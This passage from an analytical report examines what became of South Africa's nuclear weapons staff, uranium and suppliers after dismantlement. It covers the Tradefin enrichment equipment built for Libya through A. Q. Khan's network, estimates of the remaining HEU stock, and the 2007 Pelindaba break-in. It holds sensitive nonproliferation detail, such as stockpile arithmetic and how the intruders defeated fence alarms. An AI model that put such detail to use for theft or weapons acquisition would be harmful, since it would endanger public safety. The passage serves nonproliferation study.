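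Many people went on using what they had learned. A quarter of respondents said their next job was directly related to their weapons work and that their experience was very valuable in it. Another 37.5% found their experience of some value. Almost a third moved straight to another post within the AEC or the state arms group, where a later government could easily have found them. People in these jobs kept up general skills in electronics, metalwork and nuclear engineering, but got no practice in building a bomb.

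### What they were told to keep secret

Of the respondents, 67% said they had been debriefed on the need for secrecy. Some of the others were senior people who had set their own rules, and some had left before the programme ended and never heard from anyone afterwards.

People who remembered instructions about secrecy remembered different ones. Just over half (55%) understood that everything was still top secret and that they could say nothing. About 20% thought the rule covered only the technical details of designs and production, and 5% thought it also covered the names of colleagues. One person believed that secrecy had applied only until South Africa signed the NPT, and another told Buys, "I talk freely but nobody is very interested." A third had to sign a form three years after the project ended, promising to deny all knowledge of it.

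De Klerk's speech made the strictest version of the rule hard to follow. Staff who had promised to say nothing heard the president describe the programme to Parliament, and some were surprised. They then had to decide for themselves what was still secret. Most would presumably have guessed that a bomb design was, but a supplier's name, a test result or a team's solution to a manufacturing problem would have been harder to judge. Information of that kind could help a foreign programme.

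Buys recommended that a government closing such a programme give everyone the same written rules and have them sign an agreement. In his draft, former employees would promise indefinitely not to work on nuclear weapons in any country, trade in related goods without a permit or reveal technical information. He also wanted better severance pay to make up for lost income, but he did not want it described as payment for these promises, since that would mean paying people not to break the law.

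### The threat of 1994

The government had given Advena money to wind up the programme, and many of the staff believed that some of it was meant for their severance pay. Advena spent it on dismantling and conversion. A group of employees sued Denel for unfair labour practices. Then 16 former staff threatened to sell information about the programme to the highest bidder unless they received packages worth more than a million US dollars.

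Buys dates the threat to March 1994, but the Nonproliferation Review digest lists it under February and cites a *Jane's Defence Weekly* report of 2 February. If that reference is right, the threat was public by then. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency message, written in April, the 16 had worked at an AEC weapons facility. Buys says they worked at Advena, and he is more likely to be right, since he had managed the Circle plant and Advena's last layoffs were in 1993.

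According to the press reports in the American message, besides threatening to sell designs, they said they would expose the foreign suppliers of specialised equipment, and they reportedly offered to build bombs for anyone who would guarantee their salaries. The Nonproliferation Review digest adds that they threatened to give details of foreign help with delivery systems. Information about old suppliers would have been less useful to a bomb builder than drawings, but it would have badly embarrassed Armscor. Less than a year earlier, South African officials had made the IAEA agree not to ask about suppliers.

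Armscor obtained a court injunction barring the group from releasing sensitive information on "armament supply, export, import, manufacture, or research". It also warned that it would prosecute any disclosure under the secrecy laws. The 16 dropped the threat, and little more came of it in public. Some of them later told Buys in private that they had been bluffing to improve their negotiating position and had never seriously considered giving away secrets. They were still extremely unhappy with what Denel had offered.

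They had good reason to say this whether or not it was true, because the alternative was to admit planning a serious crime. The threat probably was a bluff, and the way they made it is better evidence of that than their word. Someone who meant to sell weapon secrets would have looked for a buyer quietly, not warned Armscor through the newspapers. But if the survey's proportions are right, about 150 of the 400 were retrenched, and roughly one in ten of those was angry enough to join in the threat. The injunction was also of limited use, because a South African court could do little about anyone who had already moved abroad.

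The million dollars demanded was only about half a percent of Stumpf's estimate of the whole programme's cost. One respondent complained that Armscor had settled with other former weapons staff after he left without a deal. Buys does not say whether the 16 were among those who benefited.

### How Russian scientists were treated

The United States saw a similar risk in Russia, where about 125,000 people worked in weapons enterprises in ten closed "nuclear cities". When that work ran out, the US government feared that scientists would leave to help countries that wanted the bomb, so it agreed to pay their employers to move into non-nuclear business. The University of Pretoria report describes two American programmes, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention and the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which tried to persuade US companies to set up joint ventures that would employ former weapons experts.

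The funding was modest for the size of the problem. The US Department of Energy pledged up to $30 million through 1999 to start new businesses, or $240 per weapons worker. The plan depended on attracting hundreds of millions more from private investors. Buys offers no evidence on how well it worked.

The American programmes at least tried to give people other jobs. South Africa tried this too when it converted Advena to commercial work, but the business failed, leaving most of its former staff with only a few weeks' pay and whatever work they could find. Yet South Africa's task was much easier than Russia's, because it had to find jobs for only perhaps 150 people, most of whom had qualifications that were useful outside the weapons industry.

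### Offers from abroad

Four respondents, or 3.4%, said they had received an offer of nuclear or arms work outside South Africa. One of them was abroad when the offer came and did not report it at the time. Given the margin of error, the true figure could be from zero to about 8%, which would be around 30 people out of 400.

The question also covered any kind of arms work, so a legal offer from a European electronics company would have counted. Anyone who had received an approach from a government seeking the bomb, or accepted one, had good reason to leave that off a numbered form. One respondent mentioned knowing a person who "had a contact in Syria", but gave no more detail. In another account, an AEC employee defected to the United States in the late 1970s, before South Africa had finished its first device, and the Americans gave him permanent residence after he told them about the explosives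 programme.

Thirteen respondents, or 11.2%, had worked overseas since leaving. This is almost certainly too low, because Buys had only one overseas address on his list. To fill the gap, he asked people about former colleagues. They named nine who had worked overseas, three of whom had already answered the survey, and adding the other six brought the share to 16.4%. That figure still depends on which former colleagues had kept in touch. Buys had no names at all for about 105 of the 400, and another 170 did not reply or could not be reached.

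These gaps matter because Cirincione (2004), in *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade*, mentioned reports that some South African scientists were working in the Middle East. He published this in April 2004, while Buys was still collecting replies. The reports are weak evidence, because Cirincione did not identify them and was writing about missile scientists as well as nuclear ones. But the survey is no better as evidence against them, since people who had settled in the Middle East were among those it was most likely to miss.

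Buys concluded that the former staff had posed a moderate to high risk, and he was surprised that, as far as he knew, none of them had helped another country get nuclear weapons. He suggested several possible reasons: South African law made it a crime, the staff were used to keeping secrets, few of them sympathised with countries hostile to the West, and the need-to-know rule meant that most knew only part of the programme. He also credited them with above-average integrity because they had passed strict security checks, though the 16 who made the threat had presumably passed them too. The need-to-know rule is a more convincing explanation because it limited what any one person had to sell.

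Buys's conclusion does not cover the people who enriched the uranium, because he sent them no questionnaire unless they had also worked in the weapons division. Yet the only person he reports as having been involved with a foreign weapons programme was a former enrichment employee, who joined the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. More than 5,000 people left the AEC during the cuts of the early 1990s. Most of them probably knew nothing about weapons, but some had run the enrichment process, which determined how fast the bomb programme could proceed.

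### A team growing old

The staff were young, joining the programme at just under 30 and leaving at 37 on average. Someone who was 37 during the layoffs of 1991 would be 72 in 2026, and someone who left at that age in 1993 would be 70. Those who left in the 1980s would generally be older. Most of the team must therefore be around 70 or older, and some will have died.

The scientists who did the early physics are probably the oldest. Someone who joined the AEC division at 30 in the mid-1970s would be about 80. The youngest respondent left the programme at 23 and could still be in his or her late fifties. The ages at leaving had a standard deviation of eight years. If they followed a bell curve, about one in six of those who left in 1991 would be under 65 today. The plant employed about 230 people at its peak, so probably a few dozen former staff at most are still of working age, and they would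 mainly have been junior when it closed.

But ageing was slow to have this effect. When the IAEA stopped its special monitoring of the old weapons equipment in 2004, a typical member of the team was about 50, with perhaps 15 years of work ahead. For more than 25 years after the dismantling, a South African government could have found many of the original builders still working in the country, some for the same employers. South Africa stayed disarmed during those years mainly because no government wanted them back in weapons work. Mandela had declared before the 1994 election, as Foreign Affairs reported, that South Africa must never again let its scientists and engineers produce weapons of mass destruction.

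Buys expected the knowledge to lose value as memories faded and the technology went out of date. He added that outdated technology would not deter a state or group that wanted any bomb it could get. Retired engineers can also advise younger ones, though hands-on skill is hard to pass on in conversation. A new programme would benefit somewhat from the survivors' memories of what had failed the first time, but it could no longer expect them to build the weapons.

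## South African firms that made enrichment equipment for Libya

Buys's survey missed Johan Meyer, an engineer who had worked on uranium enrichment, not on the bombs. After leaving the state programme, Meyer built up his company, Tradefin Engineering, in Vanderbijlpark, outside Johannesburg. On 1 September 2004 police searched Tradefin's factory and found 11 shipping containers packed with parts for an enrichment plant. The South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction, which controls trade in sensitive goods, reported that police took the containers to Pelindaba and that the IAEA sealed them.

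The plant was meant for Libya. The order had come through A. Q. Khan, who had used stolen designs and European suppliers to build Pakistan's enrichment plant and later sold the same technology to other countries.

### An order from Dubai

The fullest account of the deal is the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, which draws on court affidavits, factory records and statements to police by Gerhard Wisser, the managing director of Krisch Engineering in Randburg, near Johannesburg. Wisser said he met Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, who managed Khan's business with Libya, at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999. Tahir offered him a million dollars to find a company that could make pipework. Another guest was Gotthard Lerch, a German who had once worked for a vacuum pump maker and had done business with Wisser for years. Wisser passed the job to Meyer and lent him Daniel Geiges, a director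 at Krisch, to help supervise it.

Tradefin was to make the system that feeds uranium gas into centrifuges, connects them and collects what comes out. The centrifuges, the spinning machines that do the enriching, were a separate order. The drawings came from Pakistan and were so poor that Meyer complained about them and Geiges had to improve them. By May 2003 the system, a two-storey steel structure, stood complete and tested in the workshop. Two visitors who said they were Egyptians spent a week examining it. Tradefin then took it apart and packed it in sequence, so that the buyer could reassemble it by opening the containers in order. A South African official who joined the raid estimated that the equipment weighed 200 tons and was worth about 33 million dollars.

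Sources disagree about how big the finished plant would have been. The Los Angeles Times reported that Tradefin's system could serve 1,000 centrifuges. *SA's nuclear bazaar* (2006), a summary of the charge sheet in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, gives 5,832. The second figure is probably more accurate, because it comes from prosecutors who had studied the seized designs for more than a year.

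The network also sent Tradefin a machine for making centrifuge rotors. Meyer's lawyer said the firm gave up that part of the order because it could not get the right steel in South Africa. Tahir had the centrifuges made in Malaysia instead. The machine went back to Dubai in December 2001, and American officials later found it in Libya.

In October 2003 American and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying the Malaysian parts, and in December Libya renounced its weapons programme. Wisser sent Meyer a text message saying that "the bird must be destroyed, feathers and all". Meyer kept the equipment, which his lawyer said he regarded as "a work of art". The United States asked South Africa to investigate Tradefin that December, but police at first found only evidence that the rotor machine had been there and was gone, and the containers stayed in the factory for most of the next year.

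Meyer admitted knowing the system was for a nuclear plant. His lawyer said Meyer did not know it was going to Libya, but Wisser told German police that a payment from Libya had alarmed him in 2003.

### What each man had done for the state

Meyer has the clearest link to the old programme. The Los Angeles Times reports that he worked in state enrichment in the 1980s, and the charge sheet alleges that he met Wisser and Geiges because all three were involved in the same part of the programme. Neither account identifies the plant where he worked, so it is unclear whether he helped make uranium for bombs, for reactors or for both.

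Wisser was a supplier. Abdul Minty (2007) said in South Africa's report to the IAEA's board, *A Minty on illicit international nuclear weapons proliferation network*, that Krisch had long been the local agent of the German vacuum company Leybold Heraeus. A South African export-control official swore that Krisch had imported equipment for the nuclear programme in the 1980s in breach of sanctions. Wisser's own words support this. In a 1984 application for a gun licence, he wrote, "I very often carry highly confidential and classified documentation" from the nuclear and arms industries. He may have exaggerated to get the licence, but he wrote this fifteen years before the Libyan order. The application is among the court papers listed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *South African Documents*.

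The evidence linking Geiges to the state programme is thinner. The charge sheet alleges that he worked on it, but his known connection is through Krisch, which he joined in the 1970s. The evidence is weaker still for Lerch, who worked for Leybold. According to the charge sheet, a prototype valve from Leybold was "clandestinely exported" to South Africa, but the newspaper's summary does not connect Lerch personally with the shipment. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, has no known link to the programme.

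None of these men is known to have worked on the bombs. Wisser and Geiges almost certainly did not, because they immigrated in the late 1960s and, according to the University of Pretoria report, the weapons programme employed only native South Africans.

Krisch no longer made piping by 1999, so Khan probably valued Wisser for his contacts and his experience of buying equipment that foreign governments did not want sold. Firms like his had done this often under sanctions, and had also found other customers while South Africa was still building its own bombs. Minty dates the first supplies to Pakistan to 1986. According to the charge sheet, Geiges asked Meyer in the late 1980s to make part of an enrichment plant for an unnamed client, which Meyer later learned was Pakistan. Krisch allegedly also sold flow meters for uranium gas to India, Pakistan's rival.

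### Why inspectors did not find the plant

The IAEA's uranium accounts could not have revealed Tradefin's work, because the plant had never held any uranium. Site visits also missed it, since Tradefin had not been part of the weapons programme and inspectors did not visit it. Tracking machines from the old weapons sites did not help either, because Tradefin's rotor machine had come from Dubai. Inspectors on the 2004 mission cleared the old sites the same year police found the containers.

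Meyer's lawyer said that the plant stood in an open part of the factory where visitors could see it, so an inspector only needed a reason to go there. The additional protocol would have helped only if Tradefin had been under suspicion, which it does not seem to have been. Even after Libya opened its programme to inspection, the IAEA's reports on it named no South African company or individual, according to DIRCO's parliamentary answer *Implication of South African-based Companies*.

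In 1993 the IAEA had agreed not to ask about foreign suppliers. If inspectors had asked about vacuum equipment, they might have found Leybold and then its agent, Wisser's company Krisch. But identifying Wisser would not necessarily have stopped him. German authorities had already withdrawn export privileges from another of his companies after learning that it had sent nuclear-related parts to South Africa in the 1980s, and he was still in business when Tahir needed him.

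### Kelley's suspicion about magnets and rotors

Kelley suspects that Khan's network drew on more of the old programme than the prosecutions revealed. He points out that Circle also made strong magnets for South Africa's gas centrifuge project. In 1993 Advena advertised similar magnets for general sale, some strong enough to fall under the UN ban on exports to Iraq. Kelley learned in interviews in 2004 that a private company had bought the magnet technology, which later went back to the AEC. In about 1999 the AEC and a German magnet maker set up a joint company and bought a magnet plant near Somchem. The company had about 100 employees and went into liquidation in 2000. Kelley found no record of what happened to its assets, and notes that Khan was supplying Libya at the time.

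Kelley is also concerned about the workshop at Somchem that inspectors were not allowed to see. He later learned that Somchem had made centrifuge rotors from carbon fibre. He argues that a more assertive IAEA might have examined the centrifuge project in 1993 and prevented some of the later smuggling.

Kelley writes in his summary that the magnet work "may have directly benefited" Khan's network, but he later states as fact that people and equipment from the magnet project were marketed to it. For the later claim he cites *The Nuclear Express*, a history of the bomb by two other writers, and for the German partner's connection with Khan he cites a local environmental group's newsletter. The dates and places fit his suspicion, but they do not show that any South African magnet reached Khan.

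The known details of the Libyan order make the Somchem part of his theory less likely. The network wanted steel rotors, and it moved the work to Malaysia when Tradefin could not find the steel. Somchem's skill was in fibre, which would not have solved that problem. If the network had had good contacts among South Africa's rotor makers, giving the job to a pipework firm that could not do it would also have been odd.

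The magnets are harder to judge. None of Wisser's convictions concerns magnets, but prosecutors built their case around what police had seized, and a separate magnet deal might have left no evidence at Tradefin. No one appears to have independently confirmed Kelley's inference, or rebutted it. He also writes that "many South Africans" ended up in Khan's operation, but South African prosecutors named three men in the Libya cases, and only Meyer is known to have been on the programme's staff.

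### The prosecutions

Meyer agreed to testify within days of his arrest, and prosecutors withdrew the charges against him. His evidence led to the arrest of Wisser and Geiges, who both said they had thought the plant was for purifying water. According to the charge sheet, the network planned to ship the equipment through Mozambique under a fake contract for water treatment plants in Jordan.

South Africa needed help from abroad to disprove the story. Minty told the IAEA's board that some governments had cooperated fully, while others that were ideally placed to provide evidence had given little or none. He did not name any of them, but in the National Prosecuting Authority's *S v Gerhard Wisser* (2007), prosecutors thanked the United States, Britain, Malaysia, Switzerland, Spain and Jordan. They did not mention Germany, Pakistan or the United Arab Emirates, where one would expect to find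 a good deal of evidence.

Wisser changed his plea after seeing the state's evidence. On 4 September 2007 he admitted seven counts, three over Libya and four over Pakistan. The Pakistani counts covered his export of three vessels for an enrichment plant in 1995 and his forging of order forms that year to obtain vacuum equipment from Leybold. He named Khan, Tahir and Lerch as his partners, according to the US Embassy Pretoria's diplomatic cable *Aq Khan Trial* (2007). The court gave him three years of correctional supervision, which the embassy described as house arrest, and suspended prison terms totalling 18 years. It also confiscated 2.8 million euros and 6 million rand. Wisser had previously admitted to a commission of one million euros from the Libyan deal.

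Geiges, who had terminal cancer, admitted five charges in February 2008 and received a 13-year suspended sentence, the Mail & Guardian reported. A German court later sentenced Lerch to five and a half years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *German engineer guilty of helping Libya with nukes*.

Meyer, Wisser and Geiges built most of the fixed equipment for an enrichment plant and tried to export it, but none of them went to prison. In return, they cooperated with the state against the rest of the network. It is unclear how much their cooperation helped other countries. A week after Wisser's plea, the Mail & Guardian's *SA not ready to share on nuclear-smuggling ring* (2007) reported that South Africa would not pass on his information immediately because officials still had to take his statements.

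### Problems with the law

The case also exposed gaps in South African law. In *Reviewing South Africa's Non-Proliferation Policy and Strategic Trade Controls*, Reddiar (2024) reports the lead prosecutor's complaints that the Nuclear Energy Act did not define technology or make it a crime to import, export, design or possess it. Police had found five trunks of designs, photographs and manuals at Tradefin, but on this reading of the Act, the contents were only evidence because possessing them was not an offence.

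The Act covered equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, but Tradefin had used some ordinary commercial parts and arranged others in unusual ways, so prosecutors needed experts to prove what the plant was for. Wisser's plea agreement included affidavits from a specialist at Los Alamos and a retired specialist from Oak Ridge, both American nuclear weapons centres.

South Africa has since tightened its rules, though slowly. In January 2004, a month after Libya's announcement, it issued a catch-all regulation that lets officials require a permit for goods just outside the control lists if they may be meant for a weapon. Since 2010 anyone holding controlled goods has had to register. A code of conduct followed in 2022, partly to deal with negligence and other lesser offences that the main law does not punish. The government updated its control lists in 2024. A broader review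 of the law began in 2004 and produced a revised Act in 2012, but Reddiar reports that it had not been adopted by 2024.

### Dismantlement or export control

The case shows a failure of export control more clearly than a failure of dismantlement. The sales to Pakistan began four years before the Y-plant closed, so the closure cannot have caused them. South Africa then had no effective law against such exports, and a government that depended on smuggled equipment had little reason to write one. South Africa passed the Non-Proliferation Act in 1993, and Minty says the relevant legislation and regulations took effect only in 1994.

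Wisser broke the new rules almost immediately, with the shipment to Pakistan in 1995. The rotor machine entered South Africa without a permit in 2000 and left in 2001. Officials apparently noticed none of this until the United States told them where to look.

Another case suggests that the controls would have been weak even without a former bomb programme. Reddiar writes that Asher Karni, of the South African company Top Cape Technologies, supplied specialised electrical parts for Pakistan's nuclear programme. She mentions no connection between Karni and South Africa's own programme.

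De Klerk's instructions to the steering committee did not mention the contractors, which left a gap in the dismantling. The government could have listed the firms that had supplied its enrichment plants and asked customs to watch them. This would have taken little effort, and customs might have caught the 1995 shipment. But Meyer, who was only 53 when the police arrived, would still have known how an enrichment plant fits together.

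## The weapon-grade uranium South Africa kept

South Africa would not need an enrichment plant to make its first few new bombs, because it kept some of the uranium from the old ones. The metal that Armscor returned in 1991 went into a vault at Pelindaba, in a basement that the AEC had fitted out to store silver. The Nuclear Energy Corporation of South Africa (Necsa), which succeeded the AEC, still has a large part of it there, and the IAEA monitors the vault continuously.

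South Africa's possession of this uranium is legal. The NPT bans weapons, but as Kelley points out, any member that complies with its safeguards agreement may in theory hold weapon-grade uranium. Iraq and Libya were treated very differently. The IAEA removed tonnes of nuclear material from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States removed more after the 2003 invasion. The United States also removed nuclear material from Libya, even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment plants.

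Kelley attributes the difference to trust. South Africa had dismantled its weapons by choice and invited the inspectors in. The IAEA applies the same rules to every member, so it did not decide who deserved trust. Other governments forced Libya to give up its material, but none forced South Africa to.

Trust cannot fully explain why South Africa kept its uranium. Kazakhstan also cooperated, but in 1994 the United States removed about 600 kilograms of HEU from a poorly guarded site there, with the government's agreement. South Africa did not agree to give up its HEU, and no country was prepared to force a state that had just disarmed voluntarily.

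### How much is left

The size of the stock is still an official secret. The most detailed public estimate is Albright's, for the end of 2014. It gives a total of 700 to 750 kilograms of HEU:

| Form | HEU (kg) |
|---|---|
| Fresh, enriched to 80% or 90% | 220–250 |
| Fresh, enriched to about 45% | 0–75 |
| Irradiated, in spent fuel and isotope waste | 395–525 |

Fresh uranium has never been inside a reactor, so it is the easiest to use in a weapon. Irradiated uranium needs processing first.

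Albright worked out the fresh stock by subtraction. He started from the weapons programme's 478 kilograms, which had an average enrichment of 87.4%, and assumed that all of it was either 80% or 90% enriched. That gives two equations:

x + y = 478

0.80x + 0.90y = 0.874 × 478

The solution is about 124 kilograms at 80% (x) and 354 kilograms at 90% (y).

He then calculated how much of the 90% uranium the SAFARI-1 reactor had used. Between 1994 and 2009 the reactor produced about 72,900 megawatt-days of heat. At 1.25 grams of uranium-235 per megawatt-day, it consumed about 91 kilograms. Operators remove the fuel when about 45% of its uranium-235 has gone, so the fresh fuel had contained about 202 kilograms of uranium-235, or 225 kilograms of 90% HEU. That leaves 129 kilograms of the 90% uranium. Most or all of the 80% uranium also remained, depending on how much the operators had diluted for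 making isotopes.

On these figures, nearly half of the uranium once assigned to the weapons programme went into reactor fuel. The remaining fresh uranium contained between seven and nine significant quantities. The seven original cores had held 385 kilograms of HEU in total, so the remaining uranium would be enough for about four devices of the same design.

The estimate is now twelve years old, but unless somebody has secretly diluted or exported the uranium, South Africa probably still has at least 200 kilograms of fresh HEU enriched to 80% or more. In August 2024 the energy minister, Gwede Mantashe, confirmed that the country still had HEU and said its enrichment level was classified, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa Still Owns Highly Enriched Uranium, Netwerk24 Says* (2024). IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) gives no separate figure for South Africa, but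 estimates that all states without nuclear weapons together held about 4 tonnes of HEU at the start of 2025, all of it under safeguards.

### Reactor fuel and medical isotopes

The United States helped build the SAFARI-1 reactor in the 1960s and supplied its first fuel, but stopped deliveries in the mid-1970s over South Africa's weapons programme. From about 1981 the reactor ran at roughly a quarter of its full power on South Africa's own uranium, enriched to 45%. In 1994 it returned to full power and 90% enriched fuel, using uranium from the bomb programme.

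Stumpf had devised a plan to use the old weapons uranium to make medical isotopes. The main product is molybdenum-99, which decays into the isotope that hospitals use most for diagnostic scans. Operators put small pieces of uranium, called targets, into the reactor, where neutrons split some of the uranium-235. They then extract the molybdenum. South Africa became one of the world's largest suppliers, with about 20% of the market.

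This business uses up only a small fraction of the uranium-235 in each target, and Necsa stores the remaining uranium, which is still HEU. Albright estimated that 185 to 315 kilograms of uranium enriched to 45% had gone through the process by 2014. The range is wide because he had to guess the yearly requirement. The spent reactor fuel is also still highly enriched. By his figures, fuel that began at 90% would come out at about 74%. In 2011 a US official expected South Africa to send 770 spent fuel elements to the United States over the next two years, but none had left by late 2014.

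South Africa decided in 2005 to convert the reactor to low-enriched uranium (LEU), which contains less than 20% uranium-235, and finished by 2009. Converting the targets took longer, partly because foreign regulators had to approve isotopes made in the new way. The US government contributed $25 million, and South Africa stopped using HEU targets in August 2017, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2019).

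The conversion ended South Africa's civilian use of HEU but preserved the remaining stock. Before 2009 the reactor needed about 15 kilograms of 90% uranium a year, and at that rate it would have used up the fresh material by about 2018. Some South African officials had supported converting the fuel because it would save HEU for the profitable isotope targets. Once the targets used LEU as well, the uranium in the vault had no regular use.

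### The break-in of 2007

Two armed groups broke into Pelindaba on the same night in November 2007. The fullest public account comes from the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation. Its reporters relied partly on sources' descriptions of a confidential 98-page report by a private investigator.

Four men cut through the electrified fence at the edge of the cameras' view. One of them got past an anti-tampering device, disabled alarms and cut the power to part of the fence. They walked about a kilometre to the emergency control centre, found the hidden latch that secured a ladder on a fire engine, and used the ladder to climb to the upper floor. The officer on duty was a last-minute substitute who had brought her dog and her fiancé, an off-duty firefighter. The dog barked, the fiancé fought the intruders, and one of them shot him in the chest, but he survived.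 The officer phoned for help and the men fled. The second group had cut the fence about a mile away and left without going far inside.

The investigator concluded that the raiders had special training and inside help and were probably after the HEU. South African officials called the raid a routine burglary. An IAEA team that reviewed the site at South Africa's request reported in January 2008 that there was "no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas were under any threat". Under IAEA rules, the South African government had to approve that statement before publication.

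The raiders knew the alarms, cameras and ladder too well for ordinary burglars, and inside help is the most likely explanation. Their target is much less certain. Matthew Bunn, a former White House adviser, argued that nobody breaks through a 10,000-volt fence to steal a mobile phone. That is a good argument against casual thieves, but an organised gang might have wanted other equipment. The men never reached the vault, though seizing the control centre could have been the first step towards it. The police charged nobody and, according to two South African sources, never questioned the investigator's main suspects.

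The raid also exposed a limit of safeguards, which let inspectors detect missing uranium but leave the state to guard it. South Africa at first refused American help with security, but accepted after the United States offered $8 million and threatened to withhold fuel for SAFARI-1. Some of the new equipment worked badly. In 2014 a guard twice waved a reporter through a vehicle entrance because the fingerprint scanners were out of order.

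### American requests and South African refusals

The United States had already wanted the uranium out of South Africa, and the raid made this more urgent. In August 2011 President Barack Obama wrote to President Jacob Zuma, proposing that South Africa turn the uranium into harmless reactor fuel with American help. Zuma refused. Two years later Obama asked for the spent fuel instead and offered 350 kilograms of fresh LEU fuel, worth $5 million, in exchange. Zuma never accepted that offer either, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives* (2015).

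The refusals began before Zuma. Stumpf told the reporters that giving up the HEU was never part of the thinking under de Klerk or the ANC. Xolisa Mabhongo, a former ambassador to the IAEA who had moved to Necsa, doubted that any incentive would change this, saying, "It's our property." In 2012, Zuma insisted that South Africa's treaty obligations allowed it to enrich uranium to any level for peaceful purposes. He was right about the NPT, which sets no limit on enrichment.

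Stumpf asked why South Africa should give away a valuable material that had earned it a lot of foreign exchange. The question was fair while the HEU was being used to make isotopes, a business worth about $85 million a year, but it became weaker as production moved to LEU. By 2015 officials were referring to commercial uses that had not yet been discovered. The uranium would still be valuable as fuel after dilution, which is a reason to sell it for a good price rather than keep it. Albright suggested selling it to the United States or France, or bartering it for LEU.

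Minty, who led South Africa's nuclear diplomacy for most of two decades, objected mainly to unequal treatment. He argued that small stocks in countries without nuclear weapons mattered little beside the thousands of weapons held by the major powers. "People who smoke can't tell someone else not to smoke," he said. The quantities support this argument. IPFM counts about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU worldwide, with about 1,100 tonnes in weapons or available for them. South Africa's fresh weapons uranium is about 0.02 percent of the total. Gary Samore, who negotiated for the Obama administration, replied that nuclear disarmament was not going to happen and that waiting for it was an excuse for doing nothing.

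The two were arguing about different dangers. Minty's point about fairness is strong, but it does not reduce the risk of someone stealing the uranium from the vault at Pelindaba. Some South African officials also complained privately that the Americans thought Africans could not be trusted with nuclear material. But the United States had asked nine other countries without nuclear weapons to reduce their stocks, including Canada, Japan and Germany, and several had agreed. South Africa had more reason than most to refuse, because it used its uranium as leverage to press the nuclear powers to disarm, and that leverage was probably worth more to it than a shipment of free reactor fuel.

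### Relations with the United States in 2025 and 2026

The United States has since lost some of its leverage. American law requires a cooperation agreement for exports of reactors or their fuel. The agreement with South Africa expired on 4 December 2022 after 25 years. In *Mineral Resources and Energy on expiry of South Africa and USA Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, the South African Department of Mineral Resources and Energy assured the public that there was no immediate crisis. President Joe Biden had sent a proposed replacement to Congress that September, but *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin 2026), a guide for members of Congress, lists no active agreement with South Africa. Without one, the United States can no longer offer fuel for SAFARI-1 in return for better security, as it did after the break-in. A new agreement would not give it control over the old bomb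 uranium, since the standard terms cover only material that comes from American supplies or technology.

South Africa has looked for other partners. Necsa signed a memorandum on nuclear fuel with Russia's TVEL in 2023, according to SAIIA's *The Future of South Africa’s Nuclear Energy Post-123 Agreement*, and later signed one with the China National Nuclear Corporation. SAFARI-1 is due to retire in 2030, and the government is seeking foreign help to replace it, according to Energize's *SA signs MoU with China on nuclear fuel cycle*.

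On 7 February 2025 President Donald Trump halted aid to South Africa. His order, the White House's *Addressing Egregious Actions of The Republic of South Africa* (2025), accused the country of renewing its relations with Iran "to develop commercial, military, and nuclear arrangements". It gave no evidence and did not mention the HEU. Necsa's chief executive, Loyiso Tyabashe, replied that the company was not working with Iran and had no memorandum of understanding with it. Daily Maverick's *There's no nuclear collaboration between SA and Iran, says Necsa CEO* (2025) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman called the charge "preposterous" but did not answer questions about wider dealings with Iran in energy and defence. Mantashe refused to exclude Iranian or Russian companies from bidding for new power stations.

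The State Department repeated the accusation in March. President Cyril Ramaphosa's spokesman denied that South Africa had a nuclear weapons programme with Iran and challenged anyone who disagreed to produce evidence, according to the Mail & Guardian's *South Africa refutes US accusation of ‘sinister’ ties with Iran* (2025). He was denying a more serious charge than the one in the order, which did not mention nuclear weapons. The two countries had discussed helping each other's nuclear research, but there is no public evidence that anything came of it or that any South African HEU went to Iran.

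Relations worsened in 2026. In August the American ambassador delivered a message from Trump that reportedly centred on five demands. The first ones Daily Maverick described concerned farmers, a protest chant and land expropriation. In September the United States announced visa restrictions on South African officials, according to Polity's *US Ambassador declares diplomacy 'useless' as relations with S Africa on edge* (2026). A deal on the uranium looks unlikely while relations are this poor.

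### Detection and law

A South African government that wanted a bomb today would already have enough uranium for several devices, so it could skip the roughly seven years it took the country to build the Y-plant and produce its first HEU. It would still need a workshop and people who could use it.

Making a weapon from this uranium would break the NPT, the African nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons and South Africa's own 1993 act. Inspectors would also probably notice the missing ingots, and other governments would probably respond. These are serious obstacles, but a government can choose to defy them, and it can leave the NPT on three months' notice.

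Diluting the HEU would restore part of the delay, because a state that wanted weapon-grade uranium again would first have to enrich it. Albright recommended blending the fresh HEU down to just under 20%, which would produce about a tonne of reactor fuel material. South Africa has announced no plan to do this or to export the HEU. It does intend to produce new uranium of a grade similar to the diluted material. World Nuclear News' *Joint venture to produce HALEU in South Africa* (October 2026) reported that Necsa and Quantum Leap Energy, a subsidiary of the American company ASP Isotopes, would build a commercial plant at Pelindaba to produce it.

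## Enrichment skill after the weapons programme

The plant planned for Pelindaba would be the first to enrich uranium in South Africa since 1995. The American company behind it, ASP Isotopes, traces its origins to the state enrichment programme of the 1980s, according to World Nuclear News. That programme used a process that South African scientists first made work in the laboratory in the late 1960s. Enger (2008), in *South Africa's nuclear weapons programme*, notes that the process resembles a West German method and reports suspicions that South Africa had foreign help. But she adds that much of the necessary information was already in print, and that the South Africans still had to do a lot of engineering to make the process work.

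### Why the process was costly

Both of South Africa's enrichment plants used a method called Helikon, which spun a mixture of uranium gas and hydrogen inside fixed tubes to partly separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. A centrifuge spins the gas by rotating its container, but Helikon's tubes don't move, so compressors have to drive the gas itself, including all the hydrogen. Each pass separates the isotopes only slightly, so the gas has to go through many times. Kelley describes the method as energy-intensive and inefficient, and says it used dangerously large amounts of hydrogen.

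According to Enger, the operators never fully solved the problem of the two gases reacting, which had shut the Y-plant down in 1979. They controlled the reaction by watching how much solid uranium collected on the filters and replacing the filters in time, a kind of skill that is largely tacit.

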